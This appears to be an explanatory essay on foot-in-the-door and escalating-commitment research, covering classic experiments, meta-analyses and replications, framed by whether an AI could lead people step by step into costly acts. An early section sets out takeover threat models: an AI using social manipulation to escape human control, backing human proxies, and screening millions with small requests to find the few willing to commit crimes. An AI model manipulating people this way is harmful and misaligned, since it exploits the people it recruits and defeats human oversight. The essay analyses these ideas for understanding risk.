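# Foot-in-the-door and escalating commitment: can small requests lead people to costly acts?

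## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Foot-in-the-door means making a small request first so that a larger one is more likely to succeed. The name comes from door-to-door selling, where a salesperson with a foot in the door had a better chance of getting inside. The larger request, which is what the requester wanted all along, is called the target request. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested the practice experimentally in 1966, and fundraisers, sales trainers and researchers have worked with it since.

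People also increase their commitments when nobody asks them to. Someone who has put money into a project often puts in more after learning that it is failing, a pattern researchers call escalation of commitment. Whatever the person has already spent and cannot recover is a sunk cost, and on a strict economic view it should not affect the next decision.

Much of the evidence on foot-in-the-door comes from small acts, such as signing a petition or giving to a collection. It is less clear whether foot-in-the-door and escalating commitment can lead someone from a trivial favour to an act that is dangerous, criminal or ruinous. People who study cults, fraud and obedience have long asked this question, and writers on AI risk now ask a new version of it.

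### Why an AI system would need people

A system that exists only as software can write, calculate and send messages. It would need a person to carry a parcel or walk into a server room for it. It would also need a person to sign a contract or approve a payment, unless someone had given it the authority to do so.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included this need in an early account of AI risk, his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The AI would use it to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions its plans require. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. The same summary quotes an objection from the computer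 scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. In his comparison, a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much larger brain but no control over us.

Such a system would most need the acts that people are least willing to do. Almost anyone will answer a stranger's question, but very few will give a stranger access to their employer's network, and fewer still will commit a serious crime for one. A series of requests, each only slightly larger than the last, looks like a way to lead people from answering questions to these more serious acts.

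A foot-in-the-door requester works in steps and never has to make one overwhelming appeal. The requester may have weeks, and each request seems reasonable in light of what the person did last. Sceptics tend to picture a single appeal, which is a poor model of this process. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in the online essay *levels of superpersuasion*, is confident that no intelligence could put together ten words that would lead him to suicide. The essay agrees, comparing an AI behind a text window to a chess program far above human level that still loses to a mediocre player when it has only half its pieces. By default, the AI has no money, no social status to confer and no company to offer in person, and these may be most of what human persuaders rely on.

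Another essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, does not assume that the AI must be able to win over any particular person. The AI could support several human proxies, give more support to those who make progress, and wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did. As evidence that recruits exist, the essay cites people with "AI psychosis" who have wrecked their lives serving a chatbot persona, though it grants that they are probably more mentally ill than average. It also reports a friend's objection that power resembles an efficient market, and that people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks and push back. One reader added that evolution has long favoured persuasive humans, so machines may surpass us later in persuasion than in mathematics.

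The evidence on persuasion by text now goes against that reader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat championship debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising donations. The disagreement is now about whether persuasion can also lead people to much costlier acts, such as crimes.

### A scale of what compliance costs

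Ranking requests by how much they burden the person who complies helps describe how far a series of requests has taken someone. The table lists five illustrative compliance tiers. No experiment has calibrated them, and the steps between them are not equal.

| Tier | What the person stands to lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minute or two | Answering a question |
| 2 | An hour or an afternoon, in return for pay | Running a paid errand, such as collecting and posting a parcel |
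| 3 | A reprimand, or some standing at work | Breaking a minor workplace rule, such as letting in a visitor without a badge |
| 4 | Savings or a job | Handing over account access or a large sum of money |
| 5 | Liberty or life | Committing a serious crime |

An act's tier can depend on the circumstances. Sharing a login belongs in tier 3 at an office where everyone does it and in tier 4 at a bank. People also act on the cost they believe they face. A courier who thinks a parcel holds documents believes the errand is tier 2, but may legally be committing a tier 5 offence. Deception like this gets people to perform costly acts without making them more willing to, so a case in which someone was simply fooled is weak evidence that earlier steps had changed them.

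The levels in *levels of superpersuasion* instead measure the persuader's strength, from worse than a decent car salesman up to complete control of another person's movements. According to the essay, it would be surprising if a system did more than match the most charismatic leaders in history and tailor its approach to each of a great many people. Tier 5 is well within that limit, since charismatic leaders have had followers who committed crimes.

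### Three answers

Three answers are in circulation, and people who hold one of them often grant part of another.

One view is that each act changes the person and so makes the next act easier. Its best-known proponent is the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who sat in on sales training and studied the methods of military recruiters and cult leaders. Interviewed for Knowledge@W. P. Carey's *The gentle science of persuasion, part four* (2007), Cialdini attributed the effect to consistency, people's preference for acting in keeping with what they have already done. Someone who does even a small thing for a cause also comes to see themselves as a supporter of it. Psychologists call this self-perception, which means inferring one's own attitudes from what one has just done. On Cialdini's account, a commitment is most binding when the person made it actively, publicly and voluntarily.

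*The Business of Influence*, a handbook chapter by Rhoads and Cialdini, describes an Israeli experiment from 1983. Researchers asked some residents of an apartment district to sign a petition for a recreation centre for people with mental disabilities, and almost all signed. Two weeks later, collectors asked the whole neighbourhood for money. Of the residents who had signed, 92 percent gave, compared with 53 percent of those who had received no earlier visit.

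Rhoads and Cialdini also argue that salespeople and fundraisers whose methods fail go out of business, so the methods that persist across many trades probably work. This is a fair reason to think the methods bring in money. It is a weaker reason to think they make people more willing to say yes, because a method that only finds willing customers quickly would survive just as well as one that persuades unwilling customers.

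If a series of smaller requests changes people, a group that receives them should carry out the target request more often than a similar group that receives only the target request, and a longer series should lead people to costlier acts. The change should last after the requester has gone. In the strongest version of the claim, it should also appear in people with no prior leaning towards the final act. Cialdini does not go that far. "You don't create a commitment inside people that they don't already have," he told Knowledge@W. P. Carey. In his view, the persuader finds existing commitments and fits the request to them.

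Other writers think such effects are too weak and too brief to lead to costly acts. In the 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues against the idea that humans are gullible in general, though not against foot-in-the-door in particular. In an interview with Upworthy Science, *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, Mercier argues that evolution should have left us wary, because an easily manipulated species would have been in serious trouble. People check a claim against what they already believe, and they ask whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. Mercier cites a study that compared German cities where Hitler gave campaign speeches with similar cities where he gave none, and found no difference in the Nazi vote share.

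Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, makes the related argument that language models persuade as people do, with evidence and argument, and that facts matter more than psychological tricks. This may be true of opinions but not of actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compared eight approaches by counting signatures on real petitions. Factual argument about the issue came last, though not far behind asking for a series of growing verbal commitments.

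On the weak-effects view, a first request should make a modest difference at tier 1, less at each tier above, and none after enough time has passed. The view also implies that people will promise more than they deliver, and that a requester who presses too hard will run into reactance, the resistance people feel when pushed. Fraud is the obvious difficulty, since some people do hand over their savings in stages. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier accepts that people resist new ideas but argues that Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception can work. Mercier opens the book by describing how he lost 20 euros to a con artist.

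Selection may also explain why a series of requests sometimes succeeds. Unwilling people drop out along the way, and those who agree to the final request were ready to do so from the start. Mercier leans toward this explanation for extreme cases. Mercier told Upworthy Science that prophets and preachers can inspire suicidal acts only where people are already prepared for extreme action, and Nazi propaganda made antisemites readier to act on their hatred but did not sway other Germans. The portfolio of proxies in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also relies on selection.

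Random assignment can reveal selection. If the steps only sort people, they don't increase the number who finally comply, because the same people would have agreed to the target request outright. Measures taken before the first request should also distinguish people who reach the last step from those who drop out, and the number who comply should depend mainly on how many people the requester can approach.

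Real results can fall between influence and selection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their petition conversations raised signing mostly among people who already supported the cause. The study had a control group, so the conversations caused the increase, and it was not selection in the strict sense. The researchers also point out that the acts took little effort.

Small requests could be dangerous even if they only identify people who were already willing to comply. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would commit a serious crime for a persuasive stranger. A requester who reaches ten million people could then recruit a hundred. Asking all ten million outright would bring the police, but starting with small requests lets the requester hold back the dangerous one until few candidates remain. Such a scheme depends on access to many people. *levels of superpersuasion* notes that restricting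 an AI's access to people would defeat mass persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage limits persuasion more than choosing the right technique does.

### Measuring the effect of a first request

An invented example shows how researchers measure the foot-in-the-door effect. A charity's target request is that people spend a Saturday morning sorting clothes. Researchers randomly assign 400 people to two groups of 200. The control group hears only the target request, and 40 people agree, so the control rate is 20 percent. The other group first hears a small request, to put a sticker in a window, and hears the target request a week later. In that group 60 people agree, or 30 percent.

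The plainest summary is the difference, 10 percentage points. The risk ratio divides the rate after a first request by the control rate: 30 / 20 = 1.5. The odds ratio does the same with odds, meaning the number who agreed divided by the number who refused. The odds are 60 / 140 = 0.43 in the sticker group and 40 / 160 = 0.25 in the control group, and the ratio between them is 1.7. The correlation r runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely saying yes goes with having had the first request. Write *a* and *b* for the yeses and noes in the sticker group, and *c* and *d* for those in the control group. Then

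r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = 4,000 / 34,641 ≈ 0.12.

All four figures describe one result, though an odds ratio of 1.7 sounds more impressive than an r of 0.12. They diverge most when rates are very high or very low. In the Israeli collection, rates of 92 and 53 percent give a risk ratio of 1.7 but an odds ratio of about 10. For serious acts that few people agree to, some measures can instead make an effect look too small. If a first request raised compliance from one person in 10,000 to three, the risk ratio would be 3, but the difference would be 0.02 percentage points and r would be below 0.01. The risk ratio and the raw counts are therefore more useful for judging rare, serious acts, because r will be close to zero for almost any such effect.

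So far the example has counted verbal compliance, which means saying yes to a request. Behavioural compliance means carrying it out. Suppose that 30 people from the sticker group (15 percent) and 24 from the control group (12 percent) turn up on the Saturday. The gap shrinks to 3 percentage points and r falls to 0.04. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that small in groups of this size.

Selection can also distort the calculation. Suppose 150 of the 200 people agreed to the sticker, and every later yes came from that group. A researcher who counts only those 150 will report 60 out of 150, or 40 percent, which doubles the apparent effect from 10 points to 20. The comparison is unfair because it drops the 50 least cooperative people from one group but keeps their counterparts in the other. If the sticker had no effect and 40 people in each group said yes, this method would still show 27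 percent against 20. Rhoads and Cialdini's 92 percent covers only residents who signed, but nearly everyone did, so the distortion there must be small.

How long the effect lasts has to be measured separately. If someone agrees to a request one week after the sticker, that doesn't show whether they would still be more helpful in six months, or to a different charity. Researchers can only find out by going back and asking.

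## The Palo Alto telephone and lawn-sign experiments of 1966

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, reported two experiments from Palo Alto, California, one by telephone and the other on doorsteps. As the title suggests, they were interested in requests made without reward or threat. They randomly assigned people to hear either a small request before the target request or only the target request.

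### The telephone experiment

A man telephoned women picked at random from the directory and said he was from the "California Consumers' Group". His target request was that each woman let five or six men from his staff into her home for two hours to go through her cupboards and classify her household products.

Each of the four groups had 36 women, and the same man had called three of the groups three days earlier.

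| What happened three days earlier | Agreed to the visit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| He asked for answers to a few questions about soap, and put the questions to those who agreed | 19 of 36 | 52.8% |
| He asked the same thing, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents | 12 of 36 | 33.3% |
| He described the organisation and its survey, and asked for nothing | 10 of 36 | 27.8% |
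| No call | 8 of 36 | 22.2% |

Women who received the soap survey call were 31 percentage points more likely to agree than women in the control group, who had no earlier call (risk ratio 2.4, r = 0.32). A difference that large would rarely occur by chance, even in groups this small.

The researchers used the remaining groups to narrow down the cause. A woman who has already spoken to a caller may trust him more, whatever he said the first time. To test this, they made a first call to one group without requesting anything. Only two more women agreed in this group than in the group that received no first call, so familiarity with the caller's name and organisation seems to explain little of the rise.

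Another possibility is that agreeing to a small favour is enough, even if the person never does it. The caller asked some women whether they would answer questions but never put the questions to them. Of these women, 12 agreed to the visit, against 8 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the group that was questioned, 19 women agreed. Doing the favour therefore seems to have mattered more than promising it, but the gap between 19 and 12 is also within the range of chance. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that the soap survey call raised agreement than of which part of the call did so.

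Answering the questions might also matter because a woman who has been through a dull and harmless survey has some evidence that the caller really does run surveys, and better evidence than if she had only heard him describe one. The survey may therefore have changed her opinion of him rather than her opinion of herself, and comparing the four groups does not separate these two effects.

Only about two thirds of the women asked the soap questions agreed to answer them, and none of the others later agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser still counted the women who refused in their figures. Excluding them would raise the share who agreed to the visit to nearly 80 percent, or 19 of about 24 women. Comparing that share with the control group's 22 percent would repeat the unfair comparison from the sticker example.

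The refusals are consistent with selection, since a woman who will not discuss soap with a stranger is unlikely to let his colleagues search her cupboards. But if the soap survey had only identified the women who were already willing, about 8 of the 36 would have agreed to the visit, as in the control group. Instead, 19 agreed. Something about the earlier call led roughly eleven more women to agree, though chance makes that number quite uncertain.

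The first request may also have lost a few women who would have agreed to the second. About 24 women refused the soap questions across the two groups that heard the request. At the control rate, five of them would have let the men in if the caller had asked only for that, but none did. Perhaps they would always have refused, or perhaps refusing once made it easier to refuse again. The difference matters to anyone planning a series of requests, because in the second case each step risks hardening people who might have agreed to the target request outright.

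### The lawn-sign experiment

In the telephone experiment, the same man made both calls, so a woman who agreed to the visit might have felt obliged to him in particular. Freedman and Fraser ruled this out in the lawn-sign experiment by sending a different person to make each request, about two weeks apart. The later visitors did not know what, if anything, each resident had been asked before.

These visitors asked residents to have a large sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn for seven to ten days. They carried a photograph in which the badly lettered sign hid most of an attractive house. In the control group, which nobody had visited before, 4 of 24 residents (16.7 percent) agreed.

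Earlier visitors had made a small request of everyone else, either to display a three-inch sign in a house or car window or to sign a petition to California's senators. Each request was for either safe driving or keeping California beautiful, which made four groups. The table shows the share of each group that later agreed to the large sign.

| Cause of the small request | Displaying a small sign | Signing a petition |
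|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 19 of 25 (76.0%) | 11 of 23 (47.8%) |
| Keeping California beautiful | 10 of 21 (47.6%) | 9 of 19 (47.4%) |

This arrangement let Freedman and Fraser compare several explanations. One was that a person who does something for road safety may start to think about it, come to care more, and then be more willing to do something else for it. If this involvement were the only cause, the small driving sign and the driving petition should both have worked, and the requests about California's beauty should have done little.

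Another explanation is that putting up a small sign took away an excuse. Many people turn callers away by citing a rule, such as never putting up signs for anybody, and someone who has just put a sign in the window can no longer say that. If this explanation is right, the small signs should have worked whichever issue they promoted, and the petitions should have had no effect.

Neither explanation easily fits the results from the group that signed petitions about California's beauty. The petition shared neither its cause nor its task with the lawn sign, yet nearly half of that group agreed to the sign. Freedman and Fraser therefore suggested that the change was more general. After agreeing once, a resident may come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing", someone who says yes to strangers and helps good causes. Later psychologists developed this idea into the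 theory of self-perception.

The researchers suggested the self-perception explanation after seeing the results, and neither experiment measured how people saw themselves. The lawn-sign experiment also lacked a group that received a visit without a request, so any pleasant conversation with a volunteer might have made residents more welcoming to the next one. In the telephone experiment, a call without a request had little effect, which counts against this possibility, though a doorstep visit is more personal than a call.

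The higher figure for the small driving sign suggests that matching both the cause and the task adds to the general effect. Involvement and the lost excuse might both contribute to this addition. But it amounts to only about seven households, since 19 of the group's 25 members agreed to the large sign and about 12 would have agreed if the group had behaved like the other three.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

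Both experiments measured only whether people said yes to the target request. The researchers never searched a house or put up a large sign. Some of the women who agreed to the visit would surely have changed their minds when six men arrived at the door, and a householder can say yes to a volunteer just to end the conversation. Earlier contact may have made people more willing to carry out the target request, or it may have made them more reluctant to refuse to someone's face, and the results would look the same either way.

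The target requests were not very demanding either. They involved two hours of disruption, or a week or so with an ugly lawn, and come closest to tier 2 on the scale set out earlier, though without the pay. Letting a group of strangers go through the cupboards could have turned out far worse, but a woman who believed the caller would not have considered that risk. Each person also heard at most one small request before the large one, so the experiments don't show what a third or a tenth step would have done.

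The duration of the effect gives more support to the idea that people change. In the lawn-sign experiment, the effect lasted about two weeks and persisted when a different person made the second request, which is hard to explain by momentum within a single conversation.

The caller in the telephone experiment knew which group each woman belonged to, so he could have unintentionally sounded warmer or more confident with those who had answered his questions. This would be a serious objection if the telephone results stood alone. But the visitors who asked about the lawn sign did not know who was in which group, and they found gaps between the groups that were at least as large. A difference in tone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

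The lawn-sign experiment has a different weakness, which is that all the households approached on a block were in the same group. Visitors called at every third or fourth house. Neighbours tend to resemble and talk to one another, so an unusually public-spirited block, or a resident who complained to neighbours about the ugly sign, would affect the results of one group rather than all five. The 112 households in the analysis therefore provide less information than 112 separately assigned households would, and a test that treats them as independent will make the result look more certain than it is.

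As in the telephone experiment, the percentages include everyone the first visitors approached, whether or not they agreed to the small request. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a post on the textbook publisher's psychology blog, asks whether the experiment illustrates foot-in-the-door at all, since agreeing to the small request is supposed to be what matters. Counting everyone keeps the comparison with the control group fair, but it leaves open whether agreeing produced the change or hearing the request was enough. In the telephone experiment, every woman who refused the soap questions also refused the visit, which fits the usual view that people have to agree.

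According to Macmillan Learning, about 97 percent of the participants in the two experiments were women, all from one Californian town. Probably few women today would let a group of men into their homes after a phone call from a stranger. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020) report in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* that no later study has found an effect as large as the original.

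Freedman and Fraser warned that the causes were uncontroversial. Hardly anyone is against safe driving or a beautiful California, so residents who agreed to help had no principled objection to overcome. The warning matters more if Freedman and Fraser's self-image explanation is correct. People who have come to see themselves as helpers of good causes have a new reason to accept a road-safety sign, but that reason does not extend to helping with a theft and may even lead them to refuse. An unscrupulous requester would have to present the harmful act as another good cause, and would then be relying on deception at least as much as on the earlier favour.

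### The version in the textbooks

Most people encounter a simpler version of the lawn-sign experiment. *Compliance*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, reports that "virtually all" of the residents accepted the small driving sign and that 76 percent of them then agreed to the large one. Cialdini's popular book *Influence* gives the same account, with "nearly all" accepting the small sign, and adds that nearly everyone signed the petition about California's beauty.

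Freedman and Fraser did not report how many people accepted any of the small requests made on doorsteps. They wrote only that acceptance did not differ much between the groups, so it could have been high or low in all of them. Macmillan Learning looked for the source of the claim that nearly everyone accepted, could not find it in the original paper, and asked readers for help.

The claim may still be correct. A three-inch sign is a very small request, and almost everyone in the Israeli collection described earlier did sign the petition. But in the telephone experiment, a third of the women refused to answer questions about soap. If acceptance of the small driving sign had been equally low, about 17 of the 25 residents in that group would have taken it. Since 19 agreed to the large sign, at least two people would have refused the small sign and accepted the large one. Either acceptance was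 higher on the doorsteps, or agreeing to the small request was not necessary for agreeing to the target request, and the published figures do not show which.

The popular version also makes the experiment sound more consequential than it was. Cialdini imagines the regrets that residents might have had "after the billboard went up", but no billboard went up. W. W. Norton moves from the lawn signs to the slippery slopes that politicians warn about, and suggests that a modest start often leads to "much bigger things". This is a fair description of the promises people made in Palo Alto, but the experiment does not show how much bigger those things can get.

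Because of the results from the group that signed petitions about California's beauty, Cialdini now rarely signs a petition, even for a cause worth supporting. In *Influence*, the experiments follow an account of a case with far graver consequences, the Chinese camps for American prisoners in the Korean War. An interrogator might first get a prisoner to agree that the United States is not perfect, then ask for examples and a signed list of them. Later the prisoner might read the list to a discussion group and expand it into an essay. His captors could broadcast the essay by radio under his name, at which point he would have given aid to the enemy.

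Cialdini thinks the same process was at work in the camps and the lawn-sign experiment. Some prisoners did perform costly acts, unlike the participants in Palo Alto, but there was no comparison group of prisoners who were asked for the broadcast straight away. The captors also decided which letters reached the men's families, and they gave out cigarettes and fruit as prizes for essays. Edgar Schein, an American investigator whom Cialdini quotes, found that most prisoners collaborated at one time or another by doing things that seemed trivial to them, so many may never have gone on to costly acts.

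## What later experiments and meta-analyses found

By the early 1980s, researchers had run enough foot-in-the-door experiments to combine them in meta-analyses. A meta-analysis converts each experiment's result to a common measure, such as the correlation r, and averages the results. Beaman and colleagues published one in 1983. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, followed in 1984, and Fern and colleagues published another in 1986. The average r in these analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.17, well below the 0.32 of the Palo Alto telephone experiment.

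### The size of the effect

If 28 percent of people would agree to a request without a smaller one first, an r in that range means that making the smaller request leads between 8 and 16 more people in every hundred to agree. Dillard and colleagues, who estimated r at 0.17, called the effect small even under the best conditions.

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, pooled the experiments in which people had carried out the first request, not just agreed to it. In these, 41.5 percent granted the target request, compared with 28.3 percent in the control groups (r = 0.14). The risk ratio is 1.47 (41.49 / 28.25), which Burger mislabels as the odds ratio, and the actual odds ratio is about 1.8. Applying 1.47 to the control rate as an odds ratio would give about 37 percent compliance, which understates the difference between the groups by a third.

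Burger used only published studies, which probably inflates the average. In an experiment with 36 people in each group, as in the Palo Alto telephone experiment, and a control rate of 28 percent, the gap between groups must be about 23 percentage points to be statistically significant. If journals had printed only significant results from experiments this small, every one would have overstated a true effect of 13 points, the average gap in Burger's pool. Journals did print some failures, so the bias can't be that severe, but the true average may well be lower than 0.14.

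The kind of request matters too. Dillard and colleagues concluded that foot-in-the-door works only for prosocial requests, which benefit other people or a good cause. Many of the clearest successes involve such requests. In 1974, Pliner and colleagues asked residents of a small town to wear a sticker about caring for people with cancer. The next day, those residents gave more generously to a cancer collection than others did. Selection cannot explain the difference, because nobody had refused the sticker.

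Reingen and Kernan (1979) tried the method on a commercial request for information and found no significant difference from the control group in the share of people who supplied the information. Hornik and Zaig (1991) did find an effect in telephone surveys on sensitive subjects such as income and pornography. Asking milder personal questions first raised the share of people willing to answer by more than ten percentage points. This suggests that the method may not need a good cause to work, though these respondents were only answering questions.

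All of these target requests belong in tiers 1 and 2. One of the more demanding requests, from a separate 1990 experiment by James Dillard, asked people to spend several hours helping to build a hiking trail. An average across such requests can't be applied to tiers 4 and 5.

### Replications, and the opposite technique

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. As they report in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, the first request raised compliance in Ukraine in 2003 but had no significant effect in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and compliance had fallen overall.

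They attribute the results to the procedure's closeness to everyday life. This is plausible, because phone calls from unknown organisations are ordinary events, and the way people interpret them can change. Someone who has had years of sales calls may hear a few harmless questions as the start of a pitch. If so, foot-in-the-door will weaken wherever people have learned to recognise it, and requesters will have to keep finding first requests that people don't yet associate with a pitch.

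A nonsignificant result, however, may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 28 to 41 percent, an experiment needs about 200 people in each group. Few experiments in this field come near that, and Freedman and Fraser's doorstep groups had 25 people at most. Failures in three of four attempts are strong evidence against an effect as large as the original 31 percentage points, but much weaker evidence against one of 13 points.

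Door-in-the-face, another classic of the same period, has held up better. It reverses the order of the requests. The requester first asks for something so large that almost everyone refuses, then makes the smaller target request. Cialdini and colleagues tested it in 1975 by asking people to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Just under 17 percent agreed when this was the only request. Among people who had first refused to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years, 50 percent agreed.

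The usual explanation is reciprocity. The requester has given ground, so the other person feels they should give some too. Hearing about the larger task, which might make the zoo trip look easy by contrast, was not enough to produce the full effect. When people heard about both tasks at once and could choose between them, only about 25 percent agreed to the trip.

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment on another continent and found compliance rates similar to those of 1975. People who first heard a request about as small as the target complied less often than those who had turned down the extreme request, which supports the idea that the requester's retreat to a smaller request increases compliance.

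Door-in-the-face is of little use for reaching the top tiers, though. It makes a moderate request easier to grant by preceding it with a more extreme one, so a requester who wants someone to commit a serious crime would have to open by proposing something worse. Dillard and colleagues also found that it works only when the target request follows quickly. Foot-in-the-door avoids both problems because the opening request doesn't reveal what will follow and the target request can come later.

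### Saying yes and doing it

The door-in-the-face experiments are also useful because enough of them recorded both whether people agreed to a request and whether they carried it out. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012) averaged 78 comparisons of verbal compliance and 39 of behavioural compliance. The average r was 0.126 for agreeing and 0.052 for carrying out the request, and the second was too small to distinguish from zero. If 30 percent of the control group complied, those correlations would amount to about 12 more people in every hundred agreeing and about 5 more following through.

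An update, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), draws on more data, with 89 verbal comparisons and 53 behavioural ones. The average effects rose to 0.14 for verbal compliance and 0.08 for behavioural compliance, and both are now statistically significant. The behavioural effect is larger in more recent studies. So the technique seems to change what people do, but roughly half as much as what they promise to do.

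Part of the gap may come from what people had to do, since some experiments measured only promises, others measured only actions, and the requests differed. Still, we would expect a gap. A person who has just refused a stranger may agree to the second request to escape an awkward moment, and that reason no longer applies once the stranger has left.

Foot-in-the-door research could have the same problem, because many of its experiments record only whether people agree to a request. In 2013, Guéguen, Joule and colleagues had a young woman approach men walking alone and ask them to take home a 45-question survey about food and post it back. Of the men who heard only this request, 30 percent agreed. She first asked other men eight quick questions about odd jobs. When nearly everyone would answer "no" to the questions, such as whether they had ever installed a solar water heater, 60 percent then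 agreed to take the survey. When the natural answer was "yes", 83 percent did. These are some of the largest effects in the field, but they measure only agreement. The researchers supplied stamped, addressed envelopes but did not report how many surveys came back.

At the higher tiers, the gap between how many people agree and how many follow through should be wider, because there is more to regret. Someone who agrees on the phone to hand over a password may have a night to think about it before doing it.

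### What a first request might change

In the review, Burger mainly tries to explain why foot-in-the-door works in some experiments and fails in others. Burger argues that a first request sets off several psychological processes at once, some of which help the requester and some of which do not. The six processes are self-perception, reactance (which Burger links to the rules of reciprocity), conformity, consistency, attribution and commitment. Because these processes can have opposing effects, the scheme can be used to explain almost any result afterwards. It is therefore useful only if it predicts which conditions will help and which will hurt, and it does so on a few points.

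Freedman and Fraser suggested that self-perception explains the foot-in-the-door effect, and there is some evidence that a small favour changes how people describe themselves. In Dillard's hiking-trail experiment, people who had addressed envelopes for an environmental group expressed more favourable attitudes to environmental protection one to three weeks later. Others who had done the same favour were more likely to agree to work on the trail. But because Dillard measured attitudes and compliance in different people, nobody could check whether the people whose attitudes had changed were the ones who agreed.

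In 1995, Gorassini and Olson tested whether people grant a larger request because a small one has changed how they see themselves. They had people spend five to ten minutes helping to prepare an experiment, asked them how altruistic they were, and then made a larger request. On average, the helpers rated themselves higher on altruism than the control group did, and more of them granted the larger request. But the helpers who had come to see themselves as altruists were no more likely to comply than the control group. The extra compliance came from helpers whose self-image had not changed. This is evidence against the self-perception explanation, at least in its simple form, which predicts that people who come to see themselves as more altruistic will comply more.

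In *A health fundraising experiment using the "foot-in-the-door" technique* (2016), the first request made people more inclined to see themselves as supporters of cancer awareness, but it raised donations only in some subgroups. Burger and Guadagno (2003), however, found in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* that students with a clear and stable sense of themselves were more likely to help with a food drive if they had earlier signed a letter about aid for the homeless.

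Studying children is another way to test the self-perception explanation, because psychologists have argued that those under seven can't yet infer what sort of person they are from what they have done. Eisenberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1987) asked children to give up one of six toy coupons for poor children. A day or two later, the children could either play with attractive toys or do a dull job for children in hospital. The first request made no difference to five- and six-year-olds but clearly increased helping among ten- and eleven-year-olds. This fits self-perception, but it also fits any other explanation that relies on mental abilities younger children lack.

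Dolinski raises a more basic objection in *People in a freezer* (2009). Experiments often leave several days between the two requests, and the self-perception explanation seems to assume that nothing in those days affects how people see themselves, as if they had been kept in a freezer. But people hear many requests in that time and refuse some of them. If granting one small favour made someone think "I am helpful", ignoring an email that afternoon should undo it, and self-images would change far more than they do. Dolinski suggests that people grant small requests automatically, without thinking about it. They look back for guidance only when a harder request arrives, and then they remember agreeing to something similar and draw a conclusion about themselves. On this account, the first request does little to change people in the meantime, but it leaves them with a memory that a later requester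 can use.

People may also learn about helping rather than about themselves. In an experiment by Rittle (1981), some participants met a child struggling with a vending machine, and nearly all of them helped. Afterwards, they rated themselves as hardly more altruistic than other participants did, but they were less inclined to believe that helping a stranger could lead to trouble. Most had helped without being asked, so this was not a standard foot-in-the-door experiment. If the finding holds more widely, it matters for dangerous requests, because a run of favours that all end pleasantly would teach people that this requester's favours are safe. That is a reasonable conclusion, but a dishonest requester would want them to reach it.

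### Paying for the first favour

Attribution, in Burger's list, is how people explain their own behaviour. Someone who does a favour for nothing has to look for a reason in their own character or beliefs, whereas someone who is paid already has a reason. The theory's best-supported prediction is therefore that payment will weaken the foot-in-the-door effect.

In 1979, Zuckerman and colleagues telephoned people and asked for a five-minute interview about pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, a different caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products.

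| What happened first | Agreed to the long interview |
|---|---|
| No earlier call | 45.0% |
| Short interview, unpaid | 64.3% |
| Short interview, paid | 33.3% |

Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, paid some people a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. Two days later, the paid signers were less willing than the unpaid ones to work on a food drive and less likely to see themselves as altruistic. Dillard and colleagues found across many experiments that the foot-in-the-door effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive.

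A good reason for the first favor can weaken the foot-in-the-door effect, just as payment can. Uranowitz (1975) asked shoppers to watch a bag while he went to look for something he had lost. When he said it was a one-dollar bill, 80 percent of them later told another stranger that a parcel had fallen from her bag. When he said it was his wallet, only 45 percent did, not far above the 35 percent among shoppers who had not watched a bag. A lost wallet was reason enough to help, so those shoppers had no need to conclude that they were helpful people.

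A requester who recruits people through paid errands therefore loses some of the foot-in-the-door effect. The experiments didn't test what happens when the requester keeps paying and raises the pay as the errands get worse. That requester might well succeed, but much of the compliance would be due to the money.

### Consistency and commitment

If Cialdini is right that consistency drives the effect, it should be strongest in people who care most about being consistent. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) used a questionnaire to measure how much participants cared about consistency, then phoned them. They asked some participants to answer three questions about television and, immediately afterwards, to complete a 50-item questionnaire. They asked others only to complete the 50-item questionnaire.

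Among people who scored high on preference for consistency, 66 percent (33 of 50) agreed after the television questions and 50 percent (27 of 54) agreed without them. Among low scorers, the figures were 68 and 71 percent. Cialdini's account predicts this pattern, but in groups this small a 16-point gap would arise by chance about one time in ten if the questions had no effect. The 2016 fundraising experiment found something close to the reverse, with larger donations only among people who worried more and had a low to moderate preference for consistency. Personality does not yet reliably predict whom foot-in-the-door will work on.

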